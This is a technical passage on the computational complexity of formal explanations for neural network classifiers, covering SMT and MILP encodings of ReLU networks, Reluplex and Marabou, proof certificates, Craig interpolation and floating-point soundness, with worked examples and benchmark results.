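Subset-minimal explanations can also differ greatly in size. Suppose a classifier assigns class A if pixel 1 is white or if all the other pixels are white. For an all-white image with 784 pixels, pixel 1 alone is a sufficient explanation. The other 783 pixels together are also sufficient, and none of them can be removed. If a deletion search frees pixel 1 first, it returns all 783.

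### Weaker guarantees

Weakening the definition of sufficiency does not always make the smallest explanation easier to find. Bassan and colleagues classified the complexity of this problem for ReLU networks under three definitions. It is Σ2p-complete if the class has to survive every change to the free pixels within a radius, NP-complete if each free pixel takes one fixed replacement value, such as black, and NP^PP-hard if the class only has to survive with some minimum probability.

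With fixed replacement values, checking a set takes a single run of the network, so the only hard part is choosing the set. The proof starts with a formula F and first checks whether F is true when all its variables are true. If not, it builds a network that outputs 1 if F is true or if every pixel is white. The image to explain is all white, and the replacement value is black. Keeping a set S of pixels white and turning the rest black makes exactly the variables in S true. A sufficient set smaller than the whole image therefore exists if and only if F is satisfiable.

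The probabilistic definition weakens the guarantee but makes the problem harder in a different way. A single counterexample is no longer enough to reject an explanation, because the check depends on how common counterexamples are. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether at least half of all random outcomes are "yes". NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if the certificate check could use an oracle for PP.

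Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, had proved the underlying result for Boolean circuits with uniformly random inputs. Deciding whether fixing at most k variables can preserve the output with probability at least δ is NP^PP-complete for every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. At δ = 1, checking a given set of variables is in coNP.

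Part of this hardness comes from borderline cases, where the true probability is extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues removed them by introducing a gap γ: a method must accept any set whose probability is at least δ and reject any set whose probability is at most δ − γ, but may answer either way in between. Random sampling is then enough to check a set. With γ = 0.1, about 920 random images are enough to judge one set with at most a 1% chance of error, however many pixels there are. This lowers the problem's complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, but choosing the set is still NP-hard.

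### Approximating the size

Another relaxation is to accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest one. The whole image is always at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty explanation, where n is the number of pixels. Known results show that polynomial-time methods cannot guarantee a much better factor. In the table, α can be any positive number, however small, and the last column assumes P ≠ NP.

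| What the free pixels do | Finding a smallest set | Factor that no polynomial-time method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Take any value within a radius | Σ2p-complete | n^(1/2−α) |
| Take one fixed replacement value each | NP-complete | n^(1−α) |
| Vary at random, probability at least δ | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−α) |
| Vary at random, with a gap γ | in NP^BPP | n^(1−α) |

The random cases rest on a proof by Wäldchen and colleagues that the gap does not help with approximation. So sampling can replace exact probabilities when checking a set, but it does not make a nearly smallest set easy to find.

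Umans showed that Shortest Implicant Core is Σ2p-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−α), and Bassan and colleagues built on this result for changes within a radius. Translating the problem to a network copies variables, which can square the number of inputs and so halve the exponent.

They also state the bound for fixed replacement values. Their proof reduces finding the largest clique in a graph to finding a smallest explanation, but the reduction does not preserve approximation factors, because the explanation is a vertex cover, which is easy to approximate within a factor of two. The bound is still correct. To prove it, we can take the earlier construction, where F has m variables, and add pixels that F ignores until there are n in total. Fewer than m pixels are then sufficient if F is satisfiable, but otherwise all n are needed. When n is a large enough power of m, the ratio between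 these two sizes exceeds n^(1−α).

These worst-case bounds describe growth as n increases, so they do not give a factor for 784 pixels.

### Explanations averaged over many images

Some related problems become easy when the explanation concerns many images at once. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues compare local explanations, which concern one image, with global ones. The local value of a set S of pixels is the probability that a random image matching the given image on S gets the same class. The global value is the average of this probability over all given images. An explanation is a set whose value is at least δ.

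A small example shows how differently the two values behave. Suppose three pixels are each black or white at random, and the class is B if exactly one pixel is black and A otherwise. By symmetry, only the number of fixed pixels matters.

| Fixed pixels | Local value for the all-white image | Global value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| one | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

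With δ = 0.6, a deletion search for a local explanation starts with all three pixels fixed and cannot free any of them, because freeing any one would lower the value to 0.5. It returns the whole image, although the empty set has a value of 0.625. The search fails because the local value is not monotone, so fixing another pixel can lower it.

The global value never falls when we fix another pixel. If a random image with the current fixed pixels is in class A with probability p, two such images have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Now fix one more black-or-white pixel, which is white with probability q. The probability of class A becomes p1 if the pixel is white and p0 if it is black. The chance that the two images agree rises on average by 2q(1 − q)(p1 − p0)², which is never negative. A deletion search therefore works for global explanations as it does for exact ones.

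Bassan and colleagues combine this with an empirical distribution, a fixed list of stored images that stands in for all possible ones. Comparing every pair of stored images gives the global value in polynomial time. Finding a subset-minimal global explanation then takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The same holds for global contrastive explanations, which are sets of pixels that, when varied, change the class with probability at least δ.

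The corresponding local problems have no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP. The hardness proof needs only one stored image, which is all black, and reuses the construction with fixed replacement values. For decision trees, local probabilistic explanations are hard even when the features are independent and uniformly random, whereas global sufficient explanations are easy.

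The contrast for networks is not entirely direct, because the two proofs use the stored images differently. The fast algorithm only compares stored images that already agree on the fixed pixels, and never tests the network on anything outside the list. Once no two stored images match on all the fixed pixels, the global value is therefore 1, whatever the network does on other images. The hardness proof instead pastes the fixed pixels onto a stored image and runs the network on the result.

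Bassan and colleagues obtain approximation guarantees for smallest global explanations from two further properties. The global value for sufficient explanations is supermodular, so a pixel adds at least as much when more pixels are already fixed. In the table the gains are 0.031, 0.063 and 0.375. The value for contrastive explanations is submodular, so a pixel adds at most as much when more pixels are already free to vary. A greedy search that adds the most useful pixel at each step finds a contrastive explanation that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of stored images. For sufficient explanations, the factor has an extra term that depends on how unevenly the gains grow.

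Both properties require the features to be independent, and Bassan and colleagues give an example with two correlated features in which supermodularity fails. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so these guarantees do not apply to image classifiers. A global explanation identifies pixels that are informative across a collection of images, rather than explaining why one image got its label.

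They also state that no bounded approximation exists for the smallest local explanation. This is literally true for contrastive explanations, since it is already hard to decide whether one exists. For sufficient explanations, the whole image always qualifies, so returning it trivially gives an approximation within a factor of n, the number of pixels.

### What a polynomial-time method has to give up

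If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can return a sufficient and subset-minimal set for every ReLU network and every image. A polynomial-time method that always returns a sufficient set must therefore include unnecessary pixels on some inputs, as a deletion search does when its verifier is fast but incomplete. Another option is to restrict the method to a class of networks for which sufficiency is easy to check.

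Methods that only run the network on selected images do not prove sufficiency. If 1,000 random settings of the free pixels all keep the class, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of settings change it. But an adversary needs only one counterexample, and with 100 free black-or-white pixels, there could still be about 4 × 10^27 of them.

A perfect verifier would restore subset-minimality but would not give a useful bound on size. Approximating the smallest explanation within a factor of n^(1/2−α) is Σ2p-hard. Faster solvers can therefore make deletion searches practical, but even if every sufficiency check took a single step, almost certainly no polynomial-time search could guarantee a result within that factor of the smallest explanation.

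## SMT encodings: the network as a logical formula

An SMT solver decides whether any values of a formula's variables make the formula true. To check whether a set of pixels is sufficient, we write a formula that describes a counterexample, meaning an image that matches the original on the fixed pixels but gets another class. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns the variables' values, which include the counterexample's pixels. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so the set is sufficient.

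The formula joins five kinds of constraint with "and". The last column of the table gives them for the three-pixel network from the first section, with the image (1, 1, 1), x1 fixed and the other two pixels free to take any value in the full range.

| Part | General form | Three-pixel network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixels | x_i = v_i | x1 = 1 |
| Free pixels | l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i | 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 |
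| Linear layers | z = weighted sum of the previous layer + bias | z1 = x2 − x3, z2 = x3 − x2, s = 2·x1 − h1 − h2 − 0.5 |
| ReLUs | h = ite(z > 0, z, 0) | h1 = ite(z1 > 0, z1, 0), h2 = ite(z2 > 0, z2, 0) |
| Different class | another logit beats that of the original class | s ≤ 0 |

The term ite(c, a, b), short for "if-then-else", equals a if the condition c holds and b otherwise. Restricting the check to a radius ε changes only the limits l_i and u_i. When the classes are the ten digits, the last part joins nine comparisons with "or", one for each other digit. Kolárik and colleagues survey logic-based explanation methods and present this scheme as common to all of them, with differences in how the methods encode the ReLUs.

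### The four cases of the three-pixel network

Each of the two ReLUs is either on (its input is positive) or off. In each of the four combinations, the ite terms become linear and the constraints contradict one another.

| h1 | h2 | What the case requires | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x2 > x3 and x3 > x2 | Both cannot hold |
| on | off | x2 > x3 and 1.5 − (x2 − x3) ≤ 0 | x2 − x3 is at most 1, not 1.5 |
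| off | on | x3 > x2 and 1.5 − (x3 − x2) ≤ 0 | x3 − x2 is at most 1, not 1.5 |
| off | off | x2 = x3 and 1.5 ≤ 0 | 1.5 is above 0 |

The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which confirms that {x1} is sufficient. For {x2, x3}, both ReLUs are off and the constraints reduce to 2·x1 ≤ 0.5. A solver can satisfy this with x1 = 0, so {x2, x3} is not sufficient.

### Boolean search with an arithmetic check

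Most SMT solvers divide the work between two components, in a design called DPLL(T). A Boolean search engine treats each comparison, such as z1 > 0, as a true-or-false variable and chooses values for these variables. An arithmetic component then checks whether any numbers are consistent with all the choices. If none are, the engine adds a clause that rules out the conflicting combination of choices and tries another.

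The arithmetic component usually runs the simplex method. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, but some values may lie outside their bounds. It repeatedly brings an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds by changing others that can still move within their own. The constraints are satisfiable if every variable ends up within its bounds, and unsatisfiable if some variable is out of bounds and none of the variables that could correct it can move any further.

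With k unstable ReLUs, the worst case is 2^k arithmetic checks. Katz and colleagues report that general solvers come close to this worst case in practice. They tested four general solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues developed, solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds.

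### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex delays splitting a ReLU into cases. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and it allows their values to be temporarily mismatched, much as simplex lets a variable leave its bounds. Reluplex repairs a mismatch by changing one variable to fit the other, and simplex then fixes any bounds that this breaks. Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

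Katz and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and an output that is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Reluplex must determine whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, and to keep the equations true it raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5 as well. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires x to be 0.5. The second ReLU then has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which satisfies the ReLU function, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting either ReLU.

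Repairs help only in finding counterexamples. To prove that none exists, Reluplex must find a contradiction in the linear constraints of every case. It reduces the number of cases by tightening bounds during the search. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds made all the others stable. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the splits that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the first five, Reluplex undoes the last three at once.

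Proofs could still take hours. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the collision-avoidance networks, which took about 1.5 million splits in total and an average of 2.7 hours per network. It ran out of time on four more.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex but has since replaced Reluplex's central procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the new procedure, which adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and searches for values that bring this total to 0, which would give a counterexample. If it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also propagates bounds after every split, which can make more ReLUs stable.

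Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. One of the applications was VeriX, which uses Marabou for its sufficiency checks.

### More free pixels, more cases

In the first hidden layer, it is easy to calculate how many free pixels can make a ReLU unstable. Suppose a neuron's input is 1 for the original image and all its weights are 0.05 or −0.05. Within a radius of 0.05, each free pixel can lower the input by at most 0.0025, so the neuron stays on until more than 400 pixels are free. If pixels can vary over their full range, each can lower the input by as much as 0.05, so 21 free pixels can be enough to make the neuron unstable. The effect builds up in deeper layers because each neuron's range depends on the ranges of the neurons before it.

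Katz and colleagues measured how Reluplex's running time grows with the radius when all five inputs of a collision-avoidance network can vary. The table shows the times for one input point. Reluplex proved that the network's advice stays the same within each radius.

| Radius | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof about 2,400 times slower. But a larger radius can make the check faster if it includes a counterexample. For another input point, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove that there was no counterexample within a radius of 0.025, but 24 seconds to find one within 0.05.

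The slowest checks are therefore those that leave many pixels free and still end in "unsatisfiable". A search for a small explanation depends on these checks. To prove that 100 pixels of an MNIST image are a sufficient explanation, for example, the solver must rule out every counterexample when the other 684 pixels can vary.

### Unsatisfiable cores

When an SMT solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. Suppose we fix every pixel of an image and require the network to output a class other than the one it predicts. The formula is unsatisfiable because the network gives this image only one class. If the core contains the equations for only some of the pixels, those pixels are a sufficient explanation, found in a single solver call.

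The core depends on which proof the solver finds. For the three-pixel network, a solver could calculate from x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 that both ReLUs are off, and then from x1 = 1 that the score is 1.5. This proof uses all three equations, so its core is the whole image. A proof that goes through the four cases in the table above uses only x1 = 1.

Kolárik and colleagues note that some techniques extract a core with little extra computation but do not guarantee that it is small. Others return an irreducible core, from which no constraint can be removed, but are usually much slower. An irreducible core of pixel equations is a subset-minimal explanation, so computing one is as hard as finding such an explanation by any other method.

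### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but users normally have to take the answer "unsatisfiable" on trust. Verifiers are complicated programs, and researchers have found errors in several of them. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends Marabou to output a proof of unsatisfiability that a much simpler program can check.

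The proof is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each branching point is a split on a ReLU, and each leaf is a case that the solver has ruled out. A leaf stores multipliers for the linear constraints. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another.

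For the three-pixel network with h1 on and h2 off, a counterexample would have to satisfy

x2 − x3 ≥ 1.5
−x2 ≥ −1
x3 ≥ 0

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. A checker only has to do this addition for every leaf and confirm that the tree covers both states of each ReLU it splits.

In Isac and colleagues' tests on the collision-avoidance networks, producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Its own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) also formally verifies the checker.

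A certified subset-minimal explanation would need one such tree to prove that the set of pixels is sufficient, plus one counterexample per pixel to show that each is necessary. The counterexamples are small, but the tree may be huge. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tree's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

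Proofs can also speed up the search. *PICID* (2025) describes an extension of Marabou that analyses the proof for each failed case to find which splits the proof used. If a case lies below twenty splits but its proof uses only two of them, the solver can rule out that pair of choices everywhere else in the tree.

### Craig interpolation and SpEXplAIn

Craig interpolation produces new constraints, whereas an unsatisfiable core only keeps or drops existing ones. Suppose A and B are formulas that cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. Let A fix every pixel at its original value, and let B contain the pixel ranges, the network and the condition that another class wins. The interpolant is then a condition on the pixels that the original image meets, and every image within the pixel ranges that meets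 it gets the same class.

For the three-pixel network, x1 > 0.75 is an interpolant, because the score is then above 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. Another is

2·x1 − x2 + x3 > 0.5 and 2·x1 + x2 − x3 > 0.5,

which describes all images of class A exactly. Both cover images with x1 at 0.99, which the sufficient explanation {x1} leaves out. The longer one also expresses how the three pixels trade off against one another, which no list of fixed pixels can do. However, it involves every pixel, so it does not tell a user which ones matter.

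Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues built SpEXplAIn, a tool that computes such formulas with the solver OpenSMT2 (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, 2025). They tested it on two medical datasets and on MNIST. The table gives average times per explanation for an interpolation algorithm of medium strength.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | one of 50 neurons | 0.04 |
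| Obesity | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 neurons | 0.34 |
| MNIST | 784 | one of 200 neurons | 10.25 |

SpEXplAIn makes one solver call per explanation, with every pixel fixed, so it avoids the hard checks with hundreds of free pixels. Labbaf and colleagues resized MNIST images to sizes between 100 and 2,500 pixels and found that SpEXplAIn's running time stayed fairly stable as the images grew, while that of VeriX, which makes one call per pixel, rose steeply. But adding layers to the network slowed SpEXplAIn more than VeriX.

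The MNIST explanations contain 209 inequalities on average, and one algorithm that aims for larger regions produced more than 67,000. In the medical tests, unsatisfiable cores could shorten the formulas considerably. For heart attack risk, an exhaustive reduction cut one kind of explanation from 51 inequalities to about 4 but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On MNIST, even a simple reduction of these explanations exceeded the limit of two hours for 50 images, so SpEXplAIn can quickly prove something about an image but cannot quickly turn the proof into a short explanation.

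### Using the neurons' states on the original image

Extra layers slow a general-purpose solver down even when every pixel is fixed. Running the network once would show which ReLUs are on, but the solver treats the network like any other formula and may spend a long time on combinations that the image rules out. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give the solver information about which ReLUs are on in two ways.

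Guiding changes the order of the search. The solver goes through the ReLUs layer by layer and first tries the state each one has on the original image. The answer stays correct because the solver can still try the other state.

Fixing a ReLU's state removes the other state from the formula. A ReLU that is on becomes h = z, and one that is off becomes h = 0. To keep the guarantee correct, the explanation must include the condition z > 0 for each ReLU fixed on and z ≤ 0 for each one fixed off, so it covers only images on which the fixed ReLUs keep their states.

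Fixing ReLUs can make an explanation much narrower, as it does in the three-pixel network. Both ReLUs have an input of exactly 0 on the image (1, 1, 1) and count as off. Fixing them adds the conditions x2 ≤ x3 and x3 ≤ x2, so the explanation covers only images in which x2 and x3 are equal. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues suggest avoiding this by not fixing ReLUs whose input is very close to 0. In a hybrid version, they also compute an adversarial example and don't fix any ReLU whose state differs between that example and the original image.

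The tests used fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. For MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs), the networks had 1 to 14 hidden layers, and the time limit was 10 or 15 minutes per explanation. Without guiding or fixing, the solver never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Guiding alone helped considerably. Fixing all ReLUs was fastest on GTSRB, but it timed out on some of the deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where the hybrid version usually did better. With 200 neurons per layer, many more runs timed out.

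On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding lay inside the one found by fixing all ReLUs, although fixing might be expected to shrink the region that an explanation covers. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises better from the simpler formula that fixing produces. This comparison used networks with 13 features, and for images they show only three MNIST digits.

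The method allows proofs for deeper networks than before, but its results are regions, not sets of pixels. For images, a single explanation can be tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. A user needs to process it further to see anything in it, for example by searching for the nearest all-darker version of the digit that the explanation still covers.

### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

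General SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions, so rounding cannot cause a wrong answer. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is at least ten times slower than using floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits. Reluplex therefore uses floating-point arithmetic. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but these checks do not guarantee a correct answer.

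Rounding errors can make a verifier accept a set that is not sufficient. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such failures and found altered images that changed the class although a complete verifier had ruled them out. One remedy is to round every result in the pessimistic direction. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) does this by replacing each number with a small interval that is certain to contain the exact value.

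A correct proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program that classifies images. That program usually rounds its results to 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that an attacker could exploit this by designing a network that passes verification but behaves differently once deployed. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not prevent this, because the deployed program still rounds.

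SMT solvers also support formulas with floating-point semantics, in which every addition rounds as it would on a computer. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues chose real arithmetic because sound solving and interpolation are much harder with floating-point formulas. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead describes writing the network as a program, usually in C, and verifying the program. The program also fixes the order of the additions, which standard file formats for networks do not specify.

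A simpler safeguard is to require a margin by replacing the condition s ≤ 0 in the formula with s ≤ m, where m is a proven limit on the rounding error of the deployed network. Without this margin, a deletion search accepts any set whose lowest score is above 0, even by a billionth. In the three-pixel network with x1 fixed, the score never falls below 0.5, so ordinary rounding errors cannot change the class.

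## MILP encodings: the network as an optimisation problem

A MILP solver minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a sufficiency check with two classes, the expression is the score s. If the lowest score over all allowed settings of the free pixels is above 0, the fixed pixels are sufficient. Otherwise, the image with the lowest score is a counterexample.

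The constraints for the pixels and the linear layers are the same as in an SMT formula. Only the ReLUs must be encoded differently, because max(0, z) is not linear.

For a classifier of ten digits, the solver can minimise the original class's lead over each of the other nine in turn. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) combines these nine problems into one. It gives each of the other classes a binary variable and requires at least one variable to be 1. If a class's variable is 1, its logit must be at least as large as the original class's, so any solution is a counterexample and the solver has nothing to minimise.

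### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between a lower limit L, which is negative, and an upper limit U, which is positive. The encoding adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the output h:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ z − L·(1 − a)
h ≤ U·a

If a is 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z. The second line then gives h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. If a is 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0. The first line then gives h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining line excludes nothing, because z stays within its limits. The four lines therefore allow exactly the pairs with h = ReLU(z).

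The constants −L and U are each a "big M", the traditional name for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. If U is too small, the encoding excludes some real images, possibly including the only counterexample. Limits that are too wide slow the solver but never cause a wrong answer. A stable ReLU needs no switch, since h = z or h = 0 describes it completely.

### The triangle relaxation

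The switches make the problem hard because each must be either 0 or 1. If they could also take any value in between, the problem would be a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time.

For a given z, the third constraint tightens as a grows and the fourth loosens. The largest possible h is where the two meet, at a = (z − L)/(U − L), which gives

h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L).

This is the straight line from the point (L, 0) to the point (U, U). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where h can exceed the true output by −L·U/(U − L). This gap is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, and 5 for limits of −10 and 10.

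The relaxed problem allows every real image and some combinations of neuron values that are impossible. Its minimum, the root bound, is therefore never above the true lowest score. A root bound above 0 proves sufficiency without further search.

In the three-pixel network from the first section, with x1 fixed at 1, the score is 1.5 − h1 − h2, and the two ReLU inputs are z1 = x2 − x3 and z2 = x3 − x2. Both range from −1 to 1. With these limits the triangles give

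h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2.

Since z1 + z2 = 0, the outputs add up to at most 1 and the root bound is 0.5. This bound equals the true lowest score, so {x1} is sufficient and the solver doesn't need to branch on whether a ReLU is on or off.

With limits of −10 and 10, the same constraints become h1 ≤ (z1 + 10)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 10)/2. The outputs can now sum to as much as 10, and the root bound falls to −8.5. The solver now has to branch, even though the network and the fixed pixels are the same.

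### Branch and bound

When the root bound is 0 or below, the solver picks a ReLU with a fractional switch and creates two cases, one with the switch fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. It solves the relaxation of each case, closes those whose bound is above 0, and splits the others again. The set is sufficient once every case is closed. If the solver finds an image with a score of 0 or below, it can stop early, because sufficiency depends only on the sign of the lowest score.

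The table shows the search for the three-pixel network with limits of −10 and 10.

| Case | Lower bound on s |
|---|---|
| no ReLU decided | −8.5 |
| h1 on | −4 |
| h1 off | −4 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 1.5 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.5 |
| h1 off, h2 on | 0.5 |
| h1 off, h2 off | 1.5 |

The solver needs seven linear programs instead of one. Recomputing the limits after the first split would reduce the number to three, because if h1 is on, x2 is at least x3, so z2 cannot be positive and h2 must be 0. A commercial solver would probably tighten these loose limits by itself in a network this small, but tightening them in a deep network takes a lot of computation.

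A solver may still have to branch even when the limits are tight. In the network P, which encodes a 3-SAT formula, the terms x − ReLU(2x − 1) penalise grey pixels. The input 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be as high as x, which cancels the penalty. The all-grey image then gives P = 0 in the relaxation for every formula, so the root bound is never high enough to prove that P stays above 0. For the unsatisfiable example with two variables and four clauses, branching on one pixel's ReLU raises the bound to 0.5 in both branches, which completes the proof.

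### The cost of tight limits

Interval arithmetic is the way to compute L and U that takes the least computation. For each neuron, it adds up the smallest and largest contributions that the ranges of the inputs allow. The resulting bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, because the pixels vary independently. In later layers they are usually too wide, because the method assumes that all neurons in the previous layer can reach their extremes on the same image.

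Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, show how interval arithmetic can give loose bounds, using two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at most 1.2, and the other computes ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these maxima to get an upper bound of 1.7 on the neurons' sum. But the two maxima require different values of x2 (0.5 and 0.2), so they cannot occur together, and the sum never exceeds 1.4.

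The excess accumulates with depth. Suppose each neuron has 50 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Its interval is then five times as wide as each input's interval. Even if the ReLUs cut every interval in half, the width grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer, and by a factor of nearly 100 over five layers.

Each freed pixel also widens the limits, so the root bound weakens during a deletion search even before more ReLUs become unstable. For example, if the first-layer weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, free pixels can take any value in their full range, and the interval is centred on 0, the triangle's greatest height grows from 1.25 with 100 free pixels to 8.75 with 700.

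The tightest limits come from using the MILP solver itself to minimise and maximise each neuron's input. This takes two optimisation problems per neuron, so a network with 230,000 ReLUs would need 460,000. Beyond the first hidden layer, these are hard problems of the same kind as the sufficiency check. Limits that hold for the whole input domain need computing only once per network, but they don't reflect which pixels a particular check holds fixed.

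Carvalho and colleagues timed how long it took to build the constraints for networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. This took about 3 to 7 seconds per network, including the search for limits. On most of the datasets, that was longer than it then took to compute an explanation.

They also compared big-M with an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that uses indicator constraints, which are rules of the form "if a = 0, then h ≤ 0". That encoding is correct without any limits, but it needs an extra variable and constraint for each neuron. Big-M was faster to build on 11 of the 12 datasets, by up to 18%. Explanation times were similar for these small networks, and indicator constraints had the lower average on seven datasets.

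### Yices2 against CPLEX

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) made an early comparison of SMT and MILP for explanations in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. For SMT they used Yices2, the fastest of four solvers in their preliminary tests. For MILP they used CPLEX, a commercial solver, and encoded the ReLUs with indicator constraints. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Each run had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain every sample in a dataset.

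The table gives average sizes and times per explanation for six of the 12 datasets. A dash means that the run did not finish.

| Dataset (features) | Subset-minimal: size | SMT (s) | MILP (s) | Smallest: size | SMT (s) | MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 0.41 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 7.89 | – | 5.14 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 7.09 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
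| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 4.07 | 2.89 |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | 5.08 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that MILP consistently outperforms SMT. On average, MILP was faster on most datasets, but Yices2 found subset-minimal explanations faster on voting and heart-statlog. The difference was larger in the slowest cases. On cleve, the slowest subset-minimal explanation took 61 seconds with Yices2 and 0.6 seconds with CPLEX.

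When computing smallest explanations, CPLEX finished nine datasets and Yices2 finished seven. On the nine that CPLEX finished, subset-minimal explanations contained 58% of the features on average, and smallest explanations contained 53%. Ignatiev and colleagues questioned whether this reduction was worth the extra time.

The MNIST networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and were trained to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation. None of the SMT solvers found one within an hour, and neither they nor CPLEX found a smallest explanation in that time. The subset-minimal explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500 of 784.

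In the experiment, a MILP solver handled 784 features when general SMT solvers could not, but only on tiny networks with two classes. The experiment left out specialised solvers such as Reluplex because the search needed to add and remove constraints efficiently between checks. Part of CPLEX's advantage may come from using floating-point numbers, where Yices2 uses exact fractions.

### Simplifying the constraints before each check

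Gomes and colleagues speed up this method by running interval arithmetic before every check. If the lowest possible logit of the original class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, they free the pixel without calling CPLEX. Otherwise, they use the intervals to simplify the big-M constraints, replacing a limit wherever the new interval is tighter and removing the switch of every ReLU that has become stable.

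This works because the intervals take the fixed pixels into account. On the MNIST networks, limits computed for the whole input domain removed none of the switches. The new limits, which account for the fixed pixels, removed 59% to 63% of the switches in the checks that interval arithmetic could not settle.

The next table compares total times with those of the original method. It covers 20 images from MNIST and 180 from Digits, a collection of digit images with 64 features each.

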